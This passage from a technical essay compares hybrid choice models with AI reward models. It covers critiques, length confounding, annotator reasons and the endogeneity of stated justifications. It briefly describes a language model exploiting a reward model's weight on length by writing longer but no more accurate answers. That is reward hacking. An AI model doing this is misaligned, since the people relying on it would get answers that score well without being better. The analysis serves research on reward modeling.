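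Even when the data are sufficient to identify the best function a network can represent, training may not find it. Vij and Walker acknowledge that human analysts may have a similar problem. If a latent attitude changes how much people care about each of 20 observed variables, the equivalent model without the attitude needs interactions between many pairs of those variables. Twenty variables form 190 possible pairs, and an analyst might never try the right combination.

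Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that text changes which function a network learns. Their neutral captions improved accuracy even though they contain no information about anyone's preferences. The captions also raised the effective rank of the network's features, a measure of how many independent directions the features use, from 47 to 79. Critiques raised it to 92, but more varied features are not necessarily better.

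### Critiques that the model writes itself

A generative reward model always has a critique available when it predicts, because it writes one. Unlike the ratings in the simulation where they helped, this critique contains no new information about the annotator. It depends only on the prompt, the answers, the model's training and random sampling. If the critique points out a wrong date, that is evidence about the answer, but not about whether a particular annotator noticed the error. In the tax example, a perfect predictor that uses only $x$ is right 55 percent of the time, and a self-written critique can't improve on that.

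Real reward models are far from perfect predictors, though, so the extra computation that comes with writing can help them. The benefit should be largest where the preferred answer depends on something that takes several steps to work out, such as whether a proof is valid.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, tested several designs with the same four-billion-parameter starting model and the same 43,201 training examples. In their own design, LatentRM, one network writes an evaluation $z$ of the candidate answers, and another reads the evaluation and gives each answer a numerical score. The probability of the observed ranking $y$ is

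$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\,p(y \mid x, z)\,],$$

which is the hybrid model's average over a latent variable, with a piece of text in place of an attitude. There is no measurement equation, because LatentRM doesn't train on anyone else's critiques. Any advantage over a model without text has to come from the computation.

Lee and colleagues maximize the average of $\log p(y \mid x, z)$, a lower bound that is easier to estimate than the logarithm of the average. If half of the evaluations give the observed choice a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.5, the true log-likelihood is $\log 0.7 = -0.36$ and the bound is −0.40. The two are equal only when every evaluation gives the choice the same probability, so training discourages variation in $z$. In a hybrid choice model, that variation represents real differences between people.

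The table compares LatentRM with the alternatives. The first column of results gives the rank correlation with the labels on held-out data, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A correlation of 0.67 corresponds to about 84 percent accuracy on pairs of answers. The other columns give percent accuracy on two benchmarks that differ from the training data.

| Design | Held-out data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
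|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, no text | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Written evaluation and score, before training | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Written evaluation and score, after training | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Numerical score from the text, separate objectives | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

On held-out data, the score-only model beats the trained generative model, which has to write its scores as text. A network that reads the evaluation and outputs a number does better than both. The effect depends on the subject. LatentRM raises the correlation from 0.61 to 0.69 in mathematics but only from 0.65 to 0.66 in general conversation, and it lowers the correlation from 0.93 to 0.85 on safety questions.

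On the two benchmarks, the generative model beats the score-only model before it has trained on any of the comparisons, so much of its advantage must come from reasoning skills the starting model already had. These benchmarks mainly test whether a model can identify the correct answer, while the reduced-form argument is about predicting what annotators choose. If most annotators overlook a wrong date, a model that catches it could score higher on such a benchmark while predicting the annotators' choices less well.

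Like the mixed logit without age, the score-only baseline is at a disadvantage. It scores each answer alone, while the other designs read all the candidates together and can see when two answers to a mathematics problem disagree, which is a useful clue. A fairer baseline would read all the candidates and score them without writing anything. Lee and colleagues also trained each design only once, so LatentRM's small lead over the version with separate objectives may be due to chance.

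They also used the reward models to train a language model, which moves its answers away from the original data. After a correction for length, a separate AI judge preferred answers from the model trained with LatentRM to those from the model trained with the score-only model in 58.5 percent of comparisons. The figure was 56.9 percent against the untrained language model, so training with the score-only model seems to have made the answers slightly worse, if anything. It was 51.5 percent against the model trained with the generative model, a difference from an even split that could be due to chance with about 1,000 comparisons.

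Comparisons between published models are harder to interpret because the models differ in size and training data as well as in whether they write critiques before scoring. In one such comparison, *Think Twice* (2025) reports that models which write critiques do not consistently beat score-only models, and that small reasoning models do worse than even weak score-only ones.

### Giving the baseline the same help

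Many critique methods use a stronger AI model to write or interpret the critiques. If the baseline gets no such help, a gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge, just as the hybrid model's apparent advantage came from age.

Yang and colleagues make their comparison fairer by using GPT-5 to write both the critiques and the neutral captions. When GPT-5 judged the edited images itself, it was right on 75.5 percent of EditReward-Bench and 61.9 percent of MMRB2, 3 to 4 points below the network trained only on rankings. Copying GPT-5's verdicts therefore can't explain why its critiques helped. The critiques may still have passed on details that GPT-5 noticed in the images but left out of the captions.

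In EnGRICH, the effect of the human critiques is harder to separate from the help of another model. Li and colleagues kept the preference labels fixed when they added human critiques, so the rise in accuracy did not come from extra labels. But more human critiques also meant more help from Qwen3.7-Max, which wrote the checklists and labeled which points the reward model's critiques had covered. The labeling probably matters little, since the network that learned to do it was almost as accurate with few human critiques as with many, but the checklists could matter a great deal. To isolate the human contribution, a developer could have Qwen3.7-Max write checklists for the same 12,000 pairs without showing it the human critiques.

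*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) controls the training procedure more tightly. It compares a reward for correct verdicts with the same reward multiplied by a measure of how well the critique's reasoning agrees with human reasoning, and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The combined reward performed better, so the agreement measure helped in that setting. But the baseline still did not use the human reasoning at all, so the comparison can't show whether a simpler use of it would have worked as well.

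Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, gave a reward model critiques from an outside language model during both training and testing. To check whether the reward model was relying only on the outside model's judgment, they had Command R+, one of the models used to write critiques, score each answer from 0 to 10. It scored the better answer higher in only 6.7 percent of reasoning questions, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, probably because it often gave both answers the same score and ties counted as errors. The 6.7 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well Command R+ can judge answers. A stronger baseline would give the reward model Command R+'s scores instead of its critiques.

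### How many comparisons a critique is worth

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a learner can rule out mistaken hypotheses sooner when a critique contains strictly more information than a right-or-wrong signal. The argument concerns language models learning to solve problems, where a critique can point to the faulty step. A critique of a preference also contains more information than the choice alone, but some of it may concern the annotator's writing habits or reasons. As in the simulation with a direct effect of age, such information need not make the estimate of $T$ more precise.

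Ye and colleagues offer the most direct estimate. They trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons with critiques and on up to 200,000 without critiques. On RewardBench, training on the 5,000 with critiques from Command R+ worked about as well as training on 90,000 without, a ratio of 18 to 1. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, it worked better than training on 200,000 without, which gives the paper's headline ratio of 40 to 1. Each comparison came with two critiques, one per answer, so the ratio per critique is about 20 to 1.

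Even this exchange rate does not estimate the value of human critiques, because the outside model also critiqued every test answer and so helped the reward model at the moment of prediction. The rate also probably overstates the benefit of critiques, because it was measured from an unusually weak starting point. With 5,000 pairs, the models did worse than chance on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, and doubling the number of pairs raised accuracy there to about 91 percent.

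Ye and colleagues' other results fit the reduced-form argument. The advantage of Command R+'s critiques had almost disappeared by 200,000 pairs. When the starting model was already trained on a lot of preference data, even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques mostly didn't help. They raised accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions from 73.9 to 82.5 percent but lowered it in the other three categories.

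Experiments by Li and colleagues offer an indirect clue about whether human critiques improve prediction. They reran the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* on only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the verdict-only method trained on all 60,000 pairs. Average accuracy was 65.9 percent for both methods with the smaller starting model, and 66.6 and 67.4 percent, respectively, with the larger. A pair with a critique could therefore be as useful as up to five pairs without critiques, but the experiment can't establish this because it has no verdict-only run on the same 12,000 pairs. If that run also reached 65.9 percent with the smaller model, the critiques would have contributed nothing and the other 48,000 labels would have been redundant.

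To estimate how many plain pairs one pair with a critique is worth, a developer could train models on several sample sizes, with and without human critiques. Both versions would get the same outside help, and neither would get new critiques from anyone else during testing. If writing a critique triples the time an annotator spends on a pair, it improves prediction per hour of work only if a pair with a critique is worth more than three plain ones.

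## Crediting a choice to the right reason

Survey answers and critiques can help explain why people choose as they do, even when they don't change predictions. With good enough indicators, a joint model can divide the combined coefficient $T = B + \Gamma A$ into a direct part, $B$, and an indirect part, $\Gamma A$, which may have opposite signs. In Vij and Walker's artificial data on bicycle ownership, each step up in age lowers the utility of owning a bicycle by 0.45 directly and raises it by 0.83 through attitudes. The mixed logit estimates only the sum, +0.38.

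### When the combined effect is the wrong one

The mixed logit's age coefficient of +0.38 is right if growing older changes people's attitudes. Someone with an even chance of owning a bicycle then has a 59 percent chance one age step later. But older people may hold different attitudes only because they grew up in a different period. If so, their attitudes stay the same as they age, and the chance falls to 39 percent. A forecast for an aging population based on the mixed logit would then wrongly predict a rise in bicycle ownership. This omitted-variable bias arises because the mixed logit leaves out attitudes and attributes their effect to age.

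Ages, survey answers and choices would look the same in both cases. Vij and Walker point out that data from a single point in time usually show only associations, and that the analyst has to judge what causes what. The joint model estimates both −0.45 and +0.38 but doesn't show which one is the right answer to the question.

The same judgment matters in the tax example, where three explanations fitted the annotators' choices and ratings equally well. Suppose the developer considers giving tax training to the annotators from outside tax, 50 percent of whom pick the accurate answer. If training makes errors seem more serious to them, all three explanations predict that 69 percent will pick the accurate answer. But perhaps tax work merely attracts people who already take errors seriously, in which case training has only the direct effect $B$. Alternatively, the developer could add a warning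 that makes errors seem one point more serious, which has the effect $\Gamma$. The last two columns give the predicted share of these annotators who would pick the accurate answer:

| Explanation | $B$ | $\Gamma A$ | Training, direct effect only | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax experience matters only through seriousness | 0 | 1 | 50% | 69% |
| Seriousness counts double | −1 | 2 | 31% | 84% |
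| Half the effect is direct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 60% |

A developer who wants to change the choices therefore needs to know which explanation is right, even though a forecaster does not.

Measurement errors cause a related problem. In Vij and Walker's simulation with misrecorded ages, the true effect of age is 0.30, but the mixed logit gives recorded age a coefficient of 0.20. An unusually high recorded age is often partly an error, so people whose recorded ages differ by three steps differ in true age by only two steps on average, which reduces the coefficient to two-thirds of the true effect. The joint model recovers 0.30 because it uses a second indicator of true age, such as income, whose errors are unrelated to the recording errors.

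The causal question is easy here, since recorded age does not cause true age. The coefficient of 0.20 is a biased estimate of the effect of aging, but it is still the right one for predicting the choices of people whose ages come from the same unreliable records.

### Longer answers that are also more accurate

Reward models face both problems. Two AI answers usually differ in many ways at once, and a comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, but longer answers also tend to be more accurate. Let $a$ and $l$ be the differences in accuracy and length between two answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.6. The utility difference is $u = a + \varepsilon$. The reward model has only a noisy measure of accuracy, equal to $a$ plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.8. Pretend again that the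 analyst could observe $u$ directly. With unlimited data, the estimated weights would be:

| What the analyst uses | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | – | 0.60 |
| Length and the noisy measure | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus a second measure with independent errors | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus a second measure that shares some of the errors | 0.67 | 0.20 |

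The first row omits accuracy, so accuracy's effect shows up in the weight on length. Adding the noisy measure of accuracy in the second row removes only half of this bias. Length keeps a weight because it still helps predict true accuracy. The noisy measure alone accounts for 61 percent of the variation in true accuracy, and adding length raises this to 68 percent.

The weight becomes harmful when answers stop resembling the training data. If a language model learns to write answers that are two standard deviations longer but no more accurate, their score rises by 0.6 while their true value stays the same. In the tax example, if the curt answer is one standard deviation more accurate than the warm one and two standard deviations shorter, its true value is 1 higher but its expected score is 0.1 lower.

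A second measure of accuracy, such as critiques coded for whether they mention errors, can correct the weights as income did for age. Among pairs with the same difference in length, $a$ has a variance of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. The error of the first measure has the same variance, so half of the remaining variation in that measure is noise, which halves its weight. The analyst can estimate the share of noise from the covariance of the two measures among these pairs, which is 0.64 when their errors are independent. Correcting for the noise doubles the weight on accuracy to 1 and brings the weight on length to 0. If annotators miss some of the same plausible mistakes as the automatic measure, the covariance is too high and the correction is too small. The last row assumes that shared errors add 0.32 to the covariance.

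*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which people's preferences depend only on content. With a noisy measure of content, ordinary regression gives length a false weight of about 0.53. The proposed remedy first strips both the preferences and the content measure of whatever length can predict, which brings the weight on length to about zero. But this step would remove the weight on length even if people did care about length. Zero is the right answer here because the simulation was set up so that length doesn't affect preferences.

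Other methods also depend on this kind of prior knowledge. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on attributes that determine quality, and treats length and formatting as spurious. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires the score to stay the same when only spurious features change. Both assumptions are reasonable for a proof, but someone reading on a phone may prefer a shorter answer. Critiques could help the developer decide whether to treat length as a reason for the preference or as spurious.

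### When the correlation changes

Even if a network can detect every relevant feature, it may need a great deal of data to separate features that usually occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this with answers that already had ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. They made the true reward one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters instruction-following, hid the ratings from the reward model, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. They then tested the model on new pairs with either the same correlation or a negative one:

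| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test on similar data would barely reveal the problem, since accuracy in the middle column falls by less than two points. The training correlation causes only part of the loss in the last column. Accuracy there drops by 4.8 points even when that correlation is zero, probably because a negative correlation makes strengths and weaknesses offset each other, leaving smaller differences in reward. A training correlation of 0.6 adds a further loss of 3.3 points, and a correlation of 0.9 adds 5.0 points. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

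The omitted variable can also be a fact about the annotator. When people judge answers to their own prompts, medical experts may both ask about specialized topics and prefer technical answers. A reward model could then learn to favor technical language on those topics, whoever is asking. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a version of this with two groups, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt in training, three different reward models all predicted its judgments on the other kind with less than 55 percent accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking annotators for their reasons, to learn their aims, and collecting comparisons that vary one feature at a time. In the tax example, a developer could lengthen the curt answer without changing its facts and ask annotators to compare the two versions.

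Stated reasons can help a reward model stay accurate when a correlation changes. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models to judge a simulated robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it, so color predicted the preferences as well as size did. Each comparison came with the stated reason that the cube was larger.

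Their method turns the reason into a direction in the network's feature space. It splits the reward into a part along that direction and a remainder, then trains the first part to explain the preference and the remainder to be about equal for the two options. This resembles an exclusion restriction, because features unrelated to the stated reason should not affect the choice. Adding reasons raised accuracy on the picking task from 95 to 99 percent with the original colors, and from 60 to 82 percent when the colors were swapped.

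How the model uses the reasons affects its results. Hwang and colleagues also tried a looser design, in which the model only predicted the reasons as an extra task alongside the preferences. It reached just 62 percent with the colors swapped. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also links reasons and preferences more loosely. Annotators tick reasons on a fixed list, and the network learns to predict the ticks.

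The stricter link is risky with real annotators because it makes no allowance for error in their reasons. In the cube experiment, a program wrote the reasons, and they were always correct. If annotators praise a wrong answer as "more complete", the method would reinforce their mistake, as the critique reward in RM-NLHF can.

### Finding and naming the dimensions

An analyst who wants to credit choices to reasons first needs a list of possible reasons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, produce one automatically. They start from a network that represents each option, such as a film or an AI answer, as 4,096 numbers. A few choices can't determine 4,096 weights, so the method reduces them to ten or fifteen:

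1. A program selects 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. For each pair, a language model writes five reasons to choose one option and five to choose the other.
3. The language model merges the reasons into themes and turns these into named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films.
4. For each dimension, the language model compares pairs of options and decides which has more of the quality. A Bradley–Terry model converts the verdicts into a score for every option.
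5. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best predicts those scores.

Let $d_t$ be the list of differences between the chosen and the rejected option on the named dimensions in a person's choice number $t$. The method estimates the person's weights $w$ by minimizing

$$-\sum_t \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-w \cdot d_t}} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-\bar w\rVert^2 .$$

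The first term is the usual logit likelihood with its sign reversed. The second pulls the weights toward zero. The third pulls them toward $\bar w$, the weights that the person's statements imply, and $\mu$ sets the strength of this pull.

After each choice, the researchers show the person statements about three dimensions, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and the person confirms or corrects them. To obtain $\bar w$, the researchers average the responses for each dimension and rescale the result to the same overall size as the weights estimated from choices alone.

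The effect is easiest to see when two dimensions always change together. Suppose an annotator's preferred answers are always ahead by equal amounts in accuracy and length. The choices then determine only the sum of the two weights, say 2, and without feedback the method splits it into 1 and 1. Now suppose the annotator confirms every statement about accuracy and rejects every one about length. After rescaling, $\bar w$ is 1.41 for accuracy and 0 for length. The gap between the estimated weights is then

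$$w_{\text{acc}} - w_{\text{len}} = \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu} \times 1.41 .$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 2$, the weights are about 1.70 and 0.30. With $\mu = 0.01$, they are 1.35 and 0.65. More choices of the same kind would not help decide between these results, because the split depends only on the statements and on how much the researchers trust them.

### Two experiments with people

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and on films with 449. They preregistered their hypotheses and tests for both experiments. Each participant made 20 choices. One group gave no feedback, a second could affirm or remove each statement, and a third could change each statement on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

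The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model predicts each choice from the same person's other choices. For the "tuned" columns, the researchers chose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ by testing them on other participants. The "as run" columns use the values from the live experiment.

| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, as run | Films, tuned | Films, as run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
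| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Adding affirm-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The first row shows the largest gains, but its baseline is the easiest to beat. Ten random directions out of 4,096 capture on average only about 0.2 percent of the variation between options, so they lose most of the useful information. Principal component analysis is a fairer baseline because it finds the ten directions that capture the most variation. The named dimensions predicted better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Naming the dimensions therefore makes a model easier to understand without making it less accurate, but most of the 7 or 8 point gain in the first row probably comes from how poor the random directions are.

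The gains from feedback are smaller. The largest, 4.5 points, is about one more correct prediction in 20. With the settings used in the live experiment, only one of the four feedback gains is clearly distinguishable from chance. The gains are greatest after the first few choices and then shrink, which fits the idea that statements matter most when choices are scarce.

For films, affirm-or-remove feedback did not improve predictions, yet participants clearly preferred the resulting description of their tastes. They may simply have recognized their own statements in it. An annotator's approval of a stated reason is therefore not proof that the reason explains the annotator's choices.

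The researchers also found fifteen dimensions for AI answers but didn't test them on people's choices. These dimensions captured only about 6 percent of the variance in the network's representation of 50 answers, compared with 15 to 17 percent for dilemmas, films and wines. The best fifteen directions would have captured about 43 percent. The 6 percent figure doesn't measure how well the dimensions explain people's choices, and it isn't necessarily a problem, since much of the variance may come from topics and wording that don't affect anyone's preference.

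The list itself is more worrying because it omits factual accuracy, though it includes conciseness, emotional resonance, depth and even sustainability. One reason may be that the language model was instructed to avoid general judgments of quality. In the tax example, the method could credit a choice to the warm tone or the short length but not to the correct date. Accuracy would again be an omitted variable, and dimensions correlated with it would get the credit.

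### How far to trust the statements

The pull toward $\bar w$ is closely related to a measurement equation. Suppose the statements measure the weights with error,

$$\bar w = w + \eta,$$

where each element of $\eta$ is normal with variance $1/\mu$. Apart from terms that do not involve $w$, the negative log-likelihood of this equation is exactly the third term that the method minimizes. The method therefore treats the statements as an indicator with a loading of 1 and a known error variance. The live experiment set $\mu$ to 2 for dilemmas and 1 for films, which means error variances of 0.5 and 1.

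A hybrid choice model would estimate the error variance along with the other parameters. That requires the part of the likelihood that the penalty leaves out, which is $-\frac{K}{2}\log\mu$ for $K$ dimensions. Without this term, the best value of $\mu$ would always be zero, because the weights fit the choices most closely when the statements are ignored. Including it makes the estimated error variance reflect how far people's statements typically are from the weights their choices reveal. If the typical gap is 0.5, $\mu$ should be about 4, and if it is 2, about 0.25. One person's 20 choices are too few to estimate the error variance well, but the researchers could have estimated a shared one from 150 people in the same group.

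Tuning $\mu$ on other participants, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did for their main results, is a reasonable substitute. For dilemmas it nearly always selected a value between 0.01 and 1, so the value used live had given the statements too much weight. But tuning still gives every dimension the same $\mu$, and people may know well that they like action films but have little idea how much they value historical authenticity. Separate measurement equations would allow for this and would also treat missing statements differently. Their current method sets $\bar w$ to zero for any dimension that a participant never saw a statement about, and pulls the weight toward zero as if the participant had claimed to be indifferent.

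Better estimates of the error variance would not make the statements independent of the choices, because participants gave feedback after choosing and the screen showed the statement that their choice implied. If someone affirmed every statement, their feedback would only repeat information from their choices, and the model would count it twice. To find out how much the participants' responses add, the researchers could compute $\bar w$ from the suggested statements alone and see how much of the gain in accuracy remains.

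## When the stated reason follows the choice

In a hybrid choice model, an attitude influences both the survey answer and the choice, but the choice does not influence the answer. That assumption is doubtful when people explain a choice they have just made, or answer questions about cars after years of driving one. Economists call this kind of problem endogeneity, meaning that an explanatory variable is correlated with the unexplained part of the outcome, for instance because the outcome influenced it.

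### The argument against attitude campaigns

Transport researchers often find that people with a better opinion of public transport use it more, and then recommend a campaign to improve its image. Kroesen and Chorus (2017), in *The role of general and specific attitudes in predicting travel behavior*, observe that such studies routinely treat correlations as causal effects. Chorus and Kroesen (2014), in *On the (im-)possibility of deriving transport policy implications from hybrid choice models*, explain why hybrid choice models do not support such a recommendation.

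An unmeasured cause may affect both an opinion and a choice. Someone who dislikes meeting other people on the way to work will tend to drive and also to rate buses poorly, and a campaign that praises the buses would not change that dislike. Choices also shape opinions, because people who ride the bus find out what it is like. People also adjust their opinions to fit what they have done, which psychologists explain as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance. Chorus and Kroesen cite findings that drivers overestimate how long public transport takes and underestimate how satisfied they would be with it.

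Any of these processes would make attitudes and choices correlate even if attitudes had no effect on choices. Asking about attitudes before presenting hypothetical trips does not solve the problem, because years of real trips may already have shaped those attitudes. Chorus and Kroesen allow a possible exception for options that do not exist yet.

Surveys nearly always measure an attitude only once, so researchers can compare people who hold different opinions but can't see what happens when one person's opinion changes. Sometimes the two comparisons give the same answer. A child who grows ten inches can reach the same shelf as another child who is already ten inches taller. Kroesen and Chorus (2020) mention typing as a case where the answers differ. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more, but a given typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Researchers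 can't tell from a single survey whether opinions about buses are more like the height example or the typing example.

Chorus and Kroesen conclude that policies that try to change behavior by changing a latent variable are "built on quicksand". A campaign to change attitudes might still work, but the model is not evidence that it will. They accept forecasts in which the population itself changes, for example as a generation with different attitudes grows up. They see fewer problems with policies aimed at the observed facts behind an attitude, such as car ownership, though they note that those facts need repeated measurement too. To learn whether a campaign works, they would survey people, show the campaign to a random half, and survey everyone again.

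### Vij and Walker's reply

Vij and Walker (2016) call these concerns legitimate but say they are not unique to hybrid choice models. Observed variables can be endogenous too. For example, someone who walks to the shops may pick a nearer shop than someone who drives, yet travel models usually treat the destination as given. Values and social norms change slowly, so a recent choice is unlikely to have shaped them. Statistical corrections for endogeneity exist, and repeated surveys would improve ordinary choice models too.

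This is a fair defense against singling out hybrid models, but it does not supply the missing evidence for a campaign. It also offers little reassurance about critiques, which mostly report perceptions, because Vij and Walker concede that attitudes and perceptions are more exposed to learning and dissonance than values are.

Vij and Walker give the example of a regional authority with two advertisements against speeding, one about a partner and a friend who disapprove and one about pressure from other drivers. They suggest dividing the airtime roughly in proportion to how strongly each factor influences speeding in the model. But drivers who speed may play down their family's disapproval to justify themselves, which would make disapproval look more powerful than it is. An authority that has to run some campaign may reasonably prefer this evidence to none, as long as it does not mistake the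 estimates for measured effects of the advertisements.

Campbell and Sandorf (2020), in *The use of latent variable models in policy*, repeat Chorus and Kroesen's warning and add a statistical one. They simulated 2,500 datasets, each with 500 people who made six choices between environmental policies and answered one three-point question about their environmental leanings. Their estimates of the latent variable's effects were biased even when they fitted the type of model that had generated the data and started the estimation from the true values. They conclude that analysts should think twice before using hybrid models.

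Their description of the model suggests a simpler explanation for at least some of the bias. It includes nothing that fixes the unit of the latent variable, so the data cannot determine that variable's standard deviation, loading and effects on utility separately. This would also explain why estimates of what people would pay for the policies were much more accurate. In any case, the simulated choices never influence the simulated survey answers, so the experiment does not test for endogeneity.

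### Following the same people over time

Repeated surveys can show whether attitudes predict later behavior among people who started out behaving alike, and whether behavior predicts later attitudes among people who started out with similar attitudes. Kroesen, Handy and Chorus (2017), in *Do attitudes cause behavior or vice versa*, did this with 1,376 Dutch people who answered the same questions in 2013 and 2014. For cars, bicycles and public transport, use and attitude influenced each other, but use had a much larger effect. People whose attitudes and behavior did not match were more likely to change their attitudes than their behavior.

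Egner, Sundfør and Fyhri (2024), in *Bike Attitudes Predict Behaviour Change, more than Vice Versa*, found the opposite among 972 Norwegians, whose attitudes to cycling predicted their later cycling more strongly than their cycling predicted their later attitudes. In a version of the model that fitted the data better, cycling had no statistically significant effect on attitudes. The surveys were about three months apart instead of a year, and Norwegians cycle less than the Dutch. Egner and colleagues think these differences probably explain the result.

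In *Cross-sectional illusions*, Mehdizadeh, Marsden and Anable (2026) reviewed 24 studies of car use and ownership. In studies that surveyed people once, the average effect of attitudes on behavior was 0.23 standard deviations. In five studies that surveyed people repeatedly, it was about 0.06, and the average effect of behavior on attitudes was about 0.07. The reviewers conclude that single surveys overstate the influence of attitudes.

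The drop from 0.23 to 0.06 exaggerates the difference, because the estimates from repeated surveys control for past behavior, which already includes the influence of past attitudes. By the psychology benchmarks the reviewers use, 0.23 is slightly above a typical effect for a single survey, and 0.06 is slightly below a typical effect for repeated surveys.

The evidence on which effect is larger is also mixed. Behavior had the larger effect in four of the five studies, but those four surveyed people only twice, which is too few times to separate lasting differences between people from changes within a person. The fifth used more than two surveys and found that attitudes had the larger effect, with 0.14 from attitudes to behavior and 0.03 in the other direction. It is the only one of the five that could meet Chorus and Kroesen's own standard, although it covers the unusual period of the COVID-19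 pandemic. The evidence that behavior affects attitudes at all is stronger, and any such effect violates the hybrid model's assumption.

### How annotators come to give their reasons

Wang and colleagues write that annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference record which of two answers they prefer, or that neither is valid, "alongside a brief justification of their choice". Annotators may check facts on the web but may not use language models. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether annotators enter the verdict or the reason first, but annotators must make a choice, at least in their head, before they can justify it.

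The procedure follows an earlier one, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail. Annotators first rated each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose between the answers and justified the choice. Because they could see both answers while rating them, they may already have had a favorite. Differences in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preferences. This could be because the ratings guided the choice or because an early favorite influenced both.

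Chorus and Kroesen's reasons for endogeneity apply to annotators to different degrees. A shared cause is easy to imagine, since someone who enjoys a friendly tone may both choose the warm tax answer and call it more complete. Learning matters less, because the annotator doesn't experience the consequences of the chosen answer, such as a missed tax deadline. The urge to justify a choice is probably stronger than in a travel survey, because the instructions ask annotators to explain their choices. Guidelines also define what makes a good answer, which gives someone who chose an answer for its tone an incentive to cite a reason the guidelines approve of.

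Filtering also links reasons to verdicts. Suppose three annotators call the warm answer "better", and a fourth, who has looked up the deadline, calls the accurate answer "much better". The developers keep the three judgments that agree most, so they discard the only one based on the right date, along with its explanation. In HelpSteer2-Preference, this kind of filtering, together with the removal of near-ties, raised a measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The remaining reasons therefore support the majority's verdict more often than the full set did.

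Psychologists have shown that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in a choice. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. In "choice blindness" experiments published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive and then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had "chosen" that face, sometimes by pointing to features that their original choice lacked.

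These experiments used options that were identical or hard to tell apart on merit, so participants could easily invent reasons for their choices. A wrong tax date, by contrast, is something anyone can check. Annotators who cite it are very likely right that the date is wrong, but they may have found the error only after choosing.

When an AI model writes the critiques, the developer may give it the verdict in advance, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-5. Including the verdict made little difference in their experiment. The risk is greater when the verdict is wrong, because a model instructed to justify it has to praise something in the worse option.

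HelpSteer2-Preference also trained one type of reward model to write a human-style justification before giving its verdict, reversing the order in which people worked. This model scored 88.1 percent on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 percent for a version trained to give only the verdict. The difference is small and could have several causes, but it is what one would expect if many justifications explain a verdict without stating what led to it.

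### How a later reason inflates its own effect

In the original tax example, half of the annotators notice the wrong date before choosing. Of those, 80 percent pick the accurate answer and 70 percent mention the error.

Now suppose instead that nobody checks the date before choosing. Annotators decide by tone and length, and 55 percent pick the accurate answer because it is short. While writing their reasons, they look for faults. Of those who picked the accurate answer, 51 percent find and mention the wrong date in the other one. Of those who picked the warm answer, 16 percent admit that its date is wrong. Nobody goes back to change the verdict. The two stories produce the same data:

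| | Error noticed before choosing | Error found while writing the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the accurate answer, mention the error | 28% | 28% |
| Pick the accurate answer, don't mention it | 27% | 27% |
| Pick the warm answer, mention the error | 7% | 7% |
| Pick the warm answer, don't mention it | 38% | 38% |
| Would pick the accurate answer if told of the error first | 80% | 55% |

An analyst who assumes the first story will estimate that 80 percent of annotators who know about the error pick the accurate answer. Even on the most cautious reading of the data, knowing about the error would appear to raise that share by 38 percentage points. In the second story, knowing about the error has no effect. More comparisons and critiques of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because every observable percentage is the same in both stories.

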